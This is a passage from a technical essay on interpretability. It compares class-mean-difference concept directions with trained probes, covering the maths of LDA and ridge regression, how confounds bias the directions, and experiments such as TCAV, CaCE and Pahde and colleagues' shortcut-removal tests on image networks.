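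The example also favours least squares, because the network represents the concept with very little noise. If the noise variance along the stripe direction rises from 0.01 to anything above 0.46, with everything else unchanged, the least-squares probe also misclassifies most of the garments in which colour and stripes indicate different classes. It relies more on colour than on stripes, even though stripes alone would still classify about 93% of garments correctly at a variance of 0.46.

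The least-squares direction can classify well without being close to the concept. If the colour direction lay 60 degrees from the stripe direction instead of 90, the class-mean difference would be 49 degrees from the concept, turned towards colour. The least-squares weights would be 30 degrees from the concept, turned away from colour to cancel it. These weights would still sort garments correctly, but neither direction would be the right vector to add to an activation to make it more striped.

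### Linear discriminant analysis and the ridge limit

Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the 1930s, corrects the class-mean difference for within-class variation. As Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains, it finds the direction along which the variance between the classes is largest relative to the variance within them:

$$w_{\mathrm{LDA}}\;\propto\;\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-),$$

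where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix within the classes. In the garment example, the formula divides the stripe part of the difference by 0.01 and the colour part by 9.25. That turns (2, 8) into (200, 0.86), the same direction as the least-squares weights.

The agreement is general for yes/no concepts. If $p$ is the share of positive examples, the total covariance of the activations is the within-class part plus a part due to the distance between the centroids:

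$$\Sigma_x=\Sigma_W+p(1-p)\,dd^{\top}.$$

For labels of 0 and 1, the least-squares weights satisfy $\Sigma_xw=p(1-p)d$. Substituting for $\Sigma_x$ and moving the second part to the right gives

$$\Sigma_W w=p(1-p)\,(1-d\cdot w)\,d,$$

so $w$ is a multiple of $\Sigma_W^{-1}d$. Marks and Tegmark's $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction is also linear discriminant analysis.

If activations vary equally in all directions within each class, $\Sigma_W$ is a multiple of the identity and the class-mean difference gives the best classifier. A confound normally breaks this condition by adding variance $\gamma^2(1-\rho^2)$ along its own direction within each class. This added variance is zero only when the correlation is perfect. One of Braun's measures of separation divides the distance between the projected class means by the standard deviation within the classes. In the garment example, this measure is 20.2 along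 the discriminant direction and 2.8 along the class-mean difference.

Ridge regression connects the two directions. With activations and labels centred, its weights are

$$w_\lambda=\Big(\Sigma_x+\frac{\lambda}{n}I\Big)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x,c).$$

For balanced labels of 1 and −1, the covariance between the features and the labels is $d/2$, where $d$ is the difference between the class means. Ridge regression with no penalty ($\lambda=0$) gives the discriminant direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* notes that a very large penalty turns the ridge direction towards the covariance, which here points along $d$. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) also finds a close connection between class-mean directions and ridge regression.

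In the garment example, the probe's direction is proportional to $(9.25+\lambda/n,\;0.04+4\lambda/n)$. A larger penalty moves it from the concept to the confound:

| Penalty $\lambda/n$ | Angle from concept | Correct when stripes and colour disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2° | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.7° | 100% |
| 0.5 | 11.8° | 37% |
| 1 | 21.5° | 0% |
| 10 | 64.3° | 0% |
| Limit (class-mean difference) | 76.0° | 0% |

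The probe's classifications fail long before its direction reaches the class-mean difference. At a penalty of 1, the probe is only 21.5 degrees from the concept direction, but the colour coordinate is five times as large as the stripe coordinate, so a modest weight on colour is enough to decide the score.

This complicates the advice to regularise probes. The kind of penalty that improved interventions on Llama-2-7B also discourages a probe from exploiting the small within-class variation that identifies a cleanly represented concept, and encourages it to use a strong confound. Which effect matters more depends on whether the data contain such a confound, and tuning the penalty for accuracy on similar data may not reveal one. In the example, that accuracy never falls below 90%.

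### Why the class-mean difference is the safest edit

Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI gave a theoretical argument for using class-mean differences to edit activations. Suppose a researcher wants to change how a network classifies an input but doesn't know how the network detects the concept. If the network uses a linear score $\beta\cdot x+\alpha$ with unknown weights $\beta$, adding a vector $u$ to the activation $x$ changes the score by $\beta\cdot u$, so the edit works only if $\beta\cdot u$ is positive.

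Belrose assumes very little about $\beta$. The network's score only has to predict the researcher's labels better than the best constant guess, under a convex loss such as logistic loss. The labels may be noisy or describe a concept slightly different from the network's own.

Every score that meets this condition has $\beta\cdot d>0$. To see why, suppose that $\beta\cdot d\le 0$, so positive examples score no higher on average than negative ones. Replacing each example's score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because the positive examples' score rises or stays the same and the negative examples' score falls or stays the same. The result is a constant guess at least as good as the original score, which contradicts the condition.

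Belrose also proves the converse, that any $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot d>0$ meets the condition after suitable rescaling and shifting. If $u$ is not parallel to $d$, some such $\beta$ has a small positive component along $d$ and a perpendicular component large enough to make $\beta\cdot u$ negative, so an edit along $u$ would move that network's score the wrong way. Only an edit along $d$ moves the score the right way for every such $\beta$, so it is optimal in the worst case.

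In the garment example, a network might compute its concept score with the weights (−3, 1). This score has the right sign for the 90% of garments in which stripes and colour agree, so we cannot rule it out from the data. Adding the true stripe direction (1, 0) would lower the score by 3, while adding (1, 4) would raise it by 1.

The guarantee holds because $d$ includes everything that separates the classes on average, including confounds. It therefore covers networks that rely on the confound as well as networks that rely on the concept. Suppose instead that the network computes its stripe score with the weights (1, 0). Adding (1, 4) then succeeds in Belrose's sense, but it moves the colour coordinate four times as far as the stripe coordinate. The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but no minimum size. Here, an edit of length 1 along (1, 4) raises the stripe score by only 0.24, compared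 with 1 for an edit of the same length along the concept.

Successful steering with a class-mean difference is therefore weak evidence that the direction is free of spurious features. Belrose's post was partly meant to explain Marks and Tegmark's interventions, but it does not explain why class-mean directions also sometimes read out a concept well on unfamiliar data.

Erasing a concept has the same side effect. Another post by EleutherAI shows that, for balanced classes, subtracting half of $d$ from every positive example and adding half of $d$ to every negative one is the smallest edit that leaves a linear classifier no better than chance. In the garment example, this removes the stripes but also lowers the colour coordinate of every striped garment by 4. The average activations become (0, 1) and (0, −9) for striped garments and (0, −1) and (0, 9) for plain ones. No linear classifier can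 now tell the classes apart, but a nonlinear one easily could, a risk the post warns about.

### Sampling error in small datasets

All of these results assume exact class averages. With $n^+$ positive and $n^-$ negative examples, the expected squared length of the error in the class-mean difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^+}{n^+}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^-}{n^-},$$

where the trace of each class's covariance matrix is its total variance, summed over all the numbers in the activation. An error too small to notice in each number can add up over thousands of them. Suppose that an activation has 2,500 numbers, each with a within-class variance of 0.04, and that the true class-mean difference has length 2. With 50 examples per class, the error is also about 2 long. In so many dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the estimate is about 45 degrees off. With 5,000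 examples per class, it is about 6 degrees off.

Fifty is a realistic number because it is the average size of a concept set in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, according to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They proved that the variance of both class-mean and logistic-regression directions falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of randomly drawn negative examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models fit this rate for $N$ from 10 to 300. On tabular data, class-mean differences varied least for a given amount of computing time. *α-TCAV* (2026) gives the same $1/N$ rate for the usual kinds of concept vector.

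Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed, so their variance reflects only variation in the negative examples. Adding negatives does not reduce the first term of the error formula. With 50 positive examples and unlimited negatives, the estimate in the 2,500-number illustration would still be about 35 degrees off. A stable estimate can also be biased, since the estimate for the confounded garments converges to (1, 4) as data is added.

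Braun tested how the class-mean difference in Llama 2-7B-Chat depends on the number of example pairs, using 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed the vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs (an angle below about 26 degrees) and 0.95 with 150 pairs (below about 18 degrees). These figures probably overstate the accuracy a little, because the subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, and the 500-pair vector has its own sampling error.

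A distractor can also become a confound by chance in a small sample. Suppose colour is independent of stripes among garments in general, and the researcher draws 50 of each class at random. The share of red garments will typically differ by about 0.1 between the two classes. With $\gamma=5$, the bias formula gives an error of 27 degrees for this difference. With 5,000 of each class, the typical error is 3 degrees. If the researcher can label the colours, choosing exactly 25 red and 25 blue garments for each class removes this error without more data. Marks and Tegmark took a similar precaution with their city statements. They drew the countries for false statements at the same rates as they occurred in true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was not disproportionately likely to be true.

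## How are tests with a known confound built?

Researchers add a known confound themselves because checking whether a direction includes a confound is hard in natural data, where nobody has a complete list of the features that accompany the concept. A full test needs a concept and a confound that the researcher can set independently, a way to vary the correlation between them, a record of what the network uses, and a counterbalanced test set. Many published tests lack one of these parts, which limits what their results can show.

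### A specification with 1,000 images

Suppose a program draws garments that are striped or plain and red or blue. It can draw all four combinations, so the researcher decides how often stripes and red occur together. In the training set below, half the garments are striped, half are red, and 90% are either striped and red or plain and blue. The test set has equal numbers of all four combinations.

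| Garment | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Striped, red | 450 | 250 |
| Striped, blue | 50 | 250 |
| Plain, red | 50 | 250 |
| Plain, blue | 450 | 250 |

The share of examples in which colour and label agree sets the strength of the confound. The correlation is twice that share minus one, so 90% agreement gives a correlation of 0.8. At 50% agreement, the correlation is zero and colour becomes a distractor. At 100%, the two middle cells, where colour and label disagree, are empty.

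The network and the probe each have their own training images, so the correlation between colour and label can be set separately for each. The correlation in the network's images determines whether colour can become a shortcut, and the correlation in the probe's images determines whether colour is a confound. An experiment that changes both correlations together cannot show which of them spoiled a direction.

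The researcher checks what the network uses by redrawing each test garment in the other colour, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and measuring how much the output changes. This step is necessary because a network may ignore a correlation in its data. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports an attempt to use Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird correlates with a water or land background. The three image models in the study did not seem to have learned the correlation, so their scores on a balanced test set were mostly noise. The final evaluation omits those scores.

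### What each measure can show

Four imaginary probes illustrate the accuracy measures. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns refer to the counterbalanced test set.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy on images like the training set | Counterbalanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Match with colour labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, without errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
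| Stripes, with 20% errors | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Colour only | 90 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Nothing (it guesses) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A probe that detects colour scores higher on an ordinary held-out test than a probe that detects stripes imperfectly. On a counterbalanced test the stripe probe scores higher, but the colour probe scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Scoring the same answers against the colour labels shows whether a probe is detecting colour or guessing.

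Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four cells' accuracies. It exposes failures that an average hides, but it is noisy. When a cell's accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 images and 3 with 250. The lowest of four noisy figures tends to fall below the true worst-group accuracy. A badly set threshold can also lower worst-group accuracy. A probe that reads only stripes but has too high a threshold will miss striped garments of both colours, whereas a confound lowers accuracy in the two cells where colour predicts the wrong label. Reporting all four accuracies distinguishes the two causes.

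The angle to a known concept direction still distinguishes between directions when their accuracy is no better than chance. In the earlier worked example, where colour was five times as strong as stripes, a ridge probe with a penalty of 1 and the class-mean difference would both score 50% on counterbalanced data, but the probe lies 21.5 degrees from the concept and the class-mean difference lies 76 degrees from it. A large angle does not always mean poor detection, because a filter that tilts away from a distractor can classify every example correctly.

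The true direction is known only in simulated activations. In a real network, the researcher has to estimate it, for instance by drawing each garment with and without stripes and averaging the difference between the two activations. That average is a class-mean difference on counterbalanced data, so measuring angles to it favours patterns over filters. This comparison is better suited to testing directions for editing than for detection.

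A change in output is evidence of different things depending on whether the researcher edits the image or the activation. Recolouring the garment in the image shows whether the network uses colour. Moving the activation along a candidate direction shows whether the network responds to that direction, but a direction that consists mostly of colour can still raise the "striped" output, as Belrose's theorem implies. The researcher can check for this with a colour classifier trained on balanced images. If a step along the "striped" direction raises the classifier's score for red, the direction contains colour.

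The effect of deleting a direction is harder to interpret. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted probe directions from the activations of small sequence models and then fitted new probes to what remained. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old probe's. Jiang's explanation is that activations can hold the same information more than once. If an activation is $(y, y)$, deleting the first coordinate leaves $y$ readable from the second, and whether the output changes depends on which copy the network uses. An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't use the feature. When Jiang deleted directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy. Deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

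Some checks that catch noise miss confounds. *Pretty Linear Liars* gives two signs that a direction is unrelated to its target. The direction's covariance with the target is no larger than sampling error, and the covariance does not reappear in a second sample. A planted confound shows neither sign because its correlation with the concept is real.

### Captions, bars and triangles

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used captions as the confound. They wrote a word at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. At a noise level of 0, the caption always named the class, and at 0.3, a random word replaced it in 30% of the pictures. They trained four networks at different noise levels and tested each on photographs without captions. High accuracy on these photographs meant that the network had learned to use the picture.

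For cabs, the networks relied on the picture at every setting, even when the caption was always right. For cucumbers, they relied on the caption at some settings and the picture at others. Kim and colleagues compared these results with their TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score. This score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along a concept direction raises the network's score for that class. The TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, identified the more important feature 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

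The caption-free test only approximately measures whether the network uses the caption, because it shows whether the network can answer from the picture alone, not whether a caption would have changed its answer. The set-up also made the caption direction easy to find. Kim and colleagues computed it from images where they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, which broke the link between caption and picture in the probe's data.

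Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, kept the link and measured use directly. Their causal concept effect is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big],$$

where $f(I)$ is the network's score for a class on image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept while keeping everything else in the image the same. In their simplest dataset, each image contains one bar, the network has to tell horizontal from vertical, and the bar is red or green. In another, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. Since they generated the images, they could make each one with and without the concept and average the change in output.

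| Concept | Share in first class | Share in second class | True effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar (horizontal, vertical) | 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| | 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| | 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| | 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object (bathroom, shower) | 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| | 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| | 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| | 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

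A researcher cannot infer what a network uses from the correlation in its training data alone. The same 60/40 split had no effect on the bar network and a small effect on the scene network. In a separate run with bars at 90/10, the network still did not use colour once it had enough training data, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. For the photographs, Goyal and colleagues had to pick two easily confused classes, because networks did not use the object when the classes were easy to tell apart.

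Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted the TCAV score. Their explanation is consistent with a colour direction that also contains orientation. But TCAV counts only the sign of each response, so a network with a tiny, consistent sensitivity to colour could also produce a score of 1.0. The experiment shows that a TCAV score can greatly overstate a concept's influence, but it does not measure how inaccurate the colour direction was.

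When nobody can redraw the image, Goyal and colleagues train a generative model to produce the altered version. On the bars and the pasted objects, the better of their two estimates came within about 0.06 of the true effect. As a negative control, they also propose adding a dummy mark to a random half of the images. The mark's estimated effect was 0.003, close to the correct value of zero.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset called Elements, in which each image contains several objects and the researcher can set their colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. To find striped triangles, a network must therefore detect stripes and a triangular shape in the same object, not just in the same image. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were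 equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle.

The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two directions for the same concept. In the second version, "red" also received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class is not defined by colour. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red.

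This is weaker evidence of what the network uses than a test with recoloured images. Perfect recognition shows that the network can do without red, but red might still raise its score, and in a dataset where every red object is a triangle, red would help identify triangles. The probe's negative examples also came from the same kind of images as the network's training set, so the two were not varied independently.

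### Planted words in prompts

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) asked language models whether film reviews were positive or negative. They planted a feature by adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They then applied methods that look for a knowledge direction without labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which the "positive" and "negative" versions of a prompt get probabilities that add up to one.

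On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, these methods did well on the normal prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% once the words were added. When scored on predicting "Banana" or "Shed" instead, two simple clustering methods did well, and many runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, reached 100%. The methods had therefore not stopped working. The researchers used a probe with random weights as a floor and logistic regression with labels as a ceiling. The logistic regression worked well in all their experiments.

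The words were independent of sentiment, so they were a distractor, not a confound. The bias formula predicts that they would not affect a class-mean difference computed with sentiment labels. A researcher could test such directions for confounds by adding "Banana" to 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones.

### Features that the network does not need

To test for unused features, the designer has to make a feature useless for the network's task and then check whether a probe can still detect it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe detected tense with 82.8% accuracy in one of these networks, compared with 82.9% when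 the network was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

Most of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, rather than from the task. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these vectors with random ones, both figures fell to about 63%, still above the chance level of 50%.

Holding a property constant gives the network no reason to use or ignore it, so the output might still change if the network were given a present-tense sentence. The researchers' synthetic test avoids this problem. The network had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at a random place in half the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although less well in networks with smaller representations. A probe could also detect the c when it appeared in all the "yes" pairs and no others,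 which made it a possible shortcut. Decoding alone therefore does not show whether a feature is unused or a shortcut.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Networks trained to name one of these features represented it better than untrained networks did, and represented the other two worse. Probes could still decode those two features above chance.

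### Turning the dial

Hermann and Lampinen also varied the correlation between features. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented colour far better than shape. They likewise favoured shape over texture when those two features both predicted the label perfectly. This order matched how easily a probe could read each feature from an untrained network. When the label depended on one feature and a second was only correlated with it, training mostly suppressed the second or left it unchanged. The degree of suppression barely depended on the correlation until the correlation was very high.

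Researchers trained networks on data in which two features predicted the label, then tested them on data in which only one still did, to find out which feature each network relied on. In one experiment, the inputs were 32-digit strings of ones and zeros. A difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time and an easy one only 80%, but the networks preferred the easy one. The easy feature was also decodable when the network had no use for it, whereas the difficult one was decodable only when the network used it. A method may therefore seem to remove an unused feature that the network hardly represented to begin with.

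*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varies the correlation between pairs of concepts in the data used to train interpretability methods. Trained probes identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, but did worse above that. One type of sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few active features, still performed well at a correlation of 1, as its theory predicts. The study suggests that with the best method, correlated features may not be a problem unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

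That limit of 0.5 does not apply to class-mean differences, which a strong confound can distort at a correlation of only 0.1. A test that varies only the correlation does not show how the distortion depends on the confound's strength.

### Baselines

A probe can also succeed by memorising. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained a second probe to predict it. The random tags have no linguistic content, so this probe can only learn them by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

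| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags, because the representation may already encode the information used to predict them. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random tags, so it would count as the least selective, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite.

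A plain control task does not detect confounds. On the 90% garments, a probe that reads only colour gets 90% of fresh images right. A probe trained on a random label for each image gets 50%, so the colour probe's selectivity of 40 points looks excellent.

Shuffling the labels within each colour solves this. If the researcher shuffles "striped" and "plain" among the red garments, and separately among the blue ones, 90% of the red garments are still labelled "striped", but the labels no longer depend on stripes. A control probe can score 90% by using colour. A probe that uses colour also scores 90% on the true labels, so its selectivity is zero, while a probe that detects stripes perfectly has a selectivity of 10 percentage points.

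*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so position is a known confound. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

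Untrained networks provide a different baseline. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network. So finding colour in a trained network is not evidence that training put it there, and a method that filters out unused features has to remove information that was present before training.

Kim and colleagues screen out meaningless directions by retraining each one, typically 500 times, with different random negative examples. They discard a direction if its TCAV scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This check would not catch a confound in the positive examples, because the confound is present in every run.

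The baseline used to correct for a confound also has error. Florian Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026) used probes to test whether a language model had seen benchmark questions during training, and subtracted a baseline for surface differences between the seen and unseen questions. Across random splits of the data, that baseline varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the random-label results used to judge significance. Including this variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

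### Do toy confounds resemble natural ones?

Planted features are often cruder than natural ones. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a real dataset is unlikely to contain reviews ending in "Banana" or "Shed", so they also tried subtler features and found that the effect weakened as the feature became less blatant. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. When the prompt only established that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes followed Alice, but the other methods mostly got the topic right.

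Toy datasets may be realistic in one respect. The planted confound is often colour, which networks represent very easily, and natural confounds can be easy to represent too. Nicolson and colleagues trained probes on photographs of skin lesions. Probes for medical concepts reached 60–75% accuracy, while probes for possible confounds such as rulers and dark corners reached 80–90%.

The main argument for toy datasets is that only they supply ground truth. Nicolson and colleagues point out that it is hard to establish how concepts relate to classes in real photographs, and Ravichander and colleagues make the same point about which linguistic skills a real task requires. But even a toy dataset gives certainty only about the data, not about what a network or probe learns from it. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, planted squares and triangles in time series and assumed that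 the networks would rely on them. Their method mostly highlighted the corners of the squares, and they suggest that the network used only part of each shape. Farquhar and colleagues likewise note that their probes may have tracked only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's opinion.

Some tests fall between toy data and natural data. Pahde and colleagues insert artefacts into real photographs, and "quirky" language models learn to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appears in the prompt. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use a probe's mistakes to look for natural confounds. They collect 50 false positives, pictures that the probe accepts although the concept is absent, and train a second direction to detect what these pictures have in common. If the two directions are similar, the original probe relies heavily on the confound. This method doesn't require inserting a confound,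 but researchers don't control the confound's strength or know exactly what it is.

A toy experiment is most useful when it varies both the strength of the planted confound and its correlation with the concept. A method that handles one planted confound may still fail on a natural one that is stronger or more correlated. If a researcher can estimate both properties for a suspected confound in real data, results from such an experiment give at least a rough prediction of the error to expect.

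## What do experiments on image models show about class centroids?

Two studies of image classifiers reached conflicting conclusions about class-mean differences. Pahde and colleagues found that these directions lie closer to the true concept direction than those of trained probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that they depend on an object's surroundings at least as much as trained probes do. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different kinds of images. Pahde and colleagues mostly planted concepts in images whose other features varied independently of the concept, while Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used everyday photographs, in which cars, for example, tend to appear with roads. The studies also used different measures, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

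### Predicting the activation from the label

A trained probe predicts a picture's label from its activation. Pahde and colleagues do the reverse and predict the activation from the label. For activations $z_i$ with labels $t_i$, they find the vectors $h$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert z_i-t_i\,h-b\rVert^2 .$$

With labels of 0 and 1, $b$ is the predicted activation for a picture without the concept, and $b+h$ is the prediction for a picture with it, where $h$ is the pattern CAV. The squared error is summed over the activation's components, so each component can be fitted separately. The best prediction for each label is the average activation of the pictures with that label, so $h$ is the difference between the two class means, like Haufe and colleagues' pattern for yes/no labels.

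Because the regressions are separate, they cannot reduce their error by using one number to cancel noise in another, which tilts a trained probe away from its concept. The pattern also scales with the activations. Suppose a pattern and a set of logistic-regression weights both point along (1, 1). If the first number in every activation becomes ten times as large, the pattern becomes (10, 1), and so does the change that the concept causes. The weights become (0.1, 1), because a larger number needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score. The two directions are then 79 degrees apart. Pahde and colleagues prove this inverse scaling for logistic regression without a penalty. In trained networks, they found that the trained directions differed most from the true one in the numbers with the highest variance, while class-mean differences showed no such tendency.

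### Timestamps, bright X-rays and synthetic birds

To find the true direction, Pahde and colleagues produced each test picture twice, once with the concept and once without. The difference between the two activations is the true direction for that picture. They measured the cosine similarity between this difference and each candidate direction, and averaged it over the pictures. Three datasets allowed them to make such pairs:

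| Dataset | The network's task | Planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | Diagnose skin lesions (25,331 photographs, eight classes) | A timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures |
| Pediatric Bone Age | Estimate age from hand X-rays (12,611 images, five age groups) | Extra brightness in 20% of the images from one age group |
| FunnyBirds | Recognise ten classes of synthetic birds (500 training images each) | One body part that defines the class, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape |

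In FunnyBirds, the other body parts are random, so the defining part is the only valid cue. The researchers removed this part by replacing it with another random part of the same kind.

They fine-tuned several networks on these datasets, including VGG16, several ResNets, two EfficientNets and a Vision Transformer. On VGG16, the class-mean difference was closer to the true direction than the direction found by a support vector machine (SVM), a margin-based classifier commonly used for concept vectors, at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. It was also closer than the directions found by logistic regression, ridge regression and lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The other convolutional networks showed the same trend. The paper plots these similarities but does not tabulate them. Rescaling the activations before training brought the trained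 probes closer to the true direction, but not as close as the class-mean difference.

The trained probes remained the better detectors, and the comparison of angles favours class means in two ways. It measures against differences within pairs, which favours patterns over filters, and it uses planted concepts that had few features regularly occurring with them. In the synthetic birds, every other part was a distractor by construction. The timestamps are a less clear case, since every stamped picture showed a melanoma. If the unstamped pictures include other diagnoses, the class-mean difference will also include melanoma features, which are a confound. Comparing stamped melanomas only with unstamped melanomas would avoid this.

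### Effects on sensitivity testing

A concept direction can detect its concept and still mislead us about what the network uses. Pahde and colleagues tested this with TCAV scores, which are 0.5 for a concept with no influence. In FunnyBirds, the network has to use the defining part, so the score should be far from 0.5. They reported the distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5.

On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the class-mean difference got the maximum score for all ten classes, and the trained directions scored lower. Most of the trained probes classified more than 90% of unseen pictures correctly, so poor detection does not explain their lower scores. The researchers traced these to noise. The effect of a small step along a direction is summed over all positions in the picture, and with trained directions, small negative effects in the background sometimes outweighed the positive effect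 at the wing or beak. On ResNet18, every method got a perfect score because the positive effect was spread over the whole picture and the noise could not reverse it.

This experiment only tests for missed influence. The paper's two-dimensional simulation shows the opposite error, finding influence where there is none. Its classifier has weights (1, −1) and the concept lies along (1, 1), so adding the concept changes the score by 1 − 1 = 0. The class-mean difference correctly gave a sensitivity of zero. The SVM direction gave a sensitivity that changed with the angle of the distractor, although the classifier and the concept stayed the same.

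### Effects on removing a shortcut

Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to make networks unlearn the timestamp and the brightness, which the networks had picked up as shortcuts. The method, Right Reason ClArC, trains the network further with an added penalty,

$$\big(\nabla_z f(z)\cdot h\big)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the output that the network computes from activation $z$. The expression in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along $h$, so the penalty pushes the network to ignore that direction. If $h$ misses the shortcut, the network can keep using it. If $h$ contains useful features as well, the network may lose those too.

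The researchers then added the artefact to every test picture and measured accuracy. The third column of the table gives the best result among four kinds of trained direction.

| Network and artefact | Before correction | Best trained direction | Class-mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
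| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer, brightness | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Vision Transformer, timestamp | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The class-mean difference was best or tied for best in seven of the eight cases, and its lead was statistically significant in four. The lead was large only for timestamps on VGG16. With the class-mean difference, the share of that network's evidence that came from the timestamp's area fell from 62% to 26%, while no trained direction brought it below 54%. For real band-aids in the skin photographs, the choice of direction hardly affected accuracy, because most of the networks barely relied on band-aids.

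The size of the class-mean difference's advantage depends on the details of the correction. In an earlier version of their study, Pahde and colleagues corrected EfficientNet-B0 for brightness and got an accuracy of 0.61 with the class-mean difference and at most 0.50 with a trained direction. In the final version, the class-mean difference gave 0.75, and three of the four trained directions came within 0.01 of that.

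The earlier version also reports an exception on ResNet18, where correcting for brightness worked better with logistic regression (0.74) than with the class-mean difference (0.67). The researchers suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the artefact. On the same network, the class-mean difference was the best direction for removing the timestamp, but using it lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 0.84 to 0.76, whereas trained directions kept accuracy at 0.82 or more. This could happen if the class-mean difference included features of melanoma as well as the timestamp, but the study did not check this.

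### Probes trained without the object

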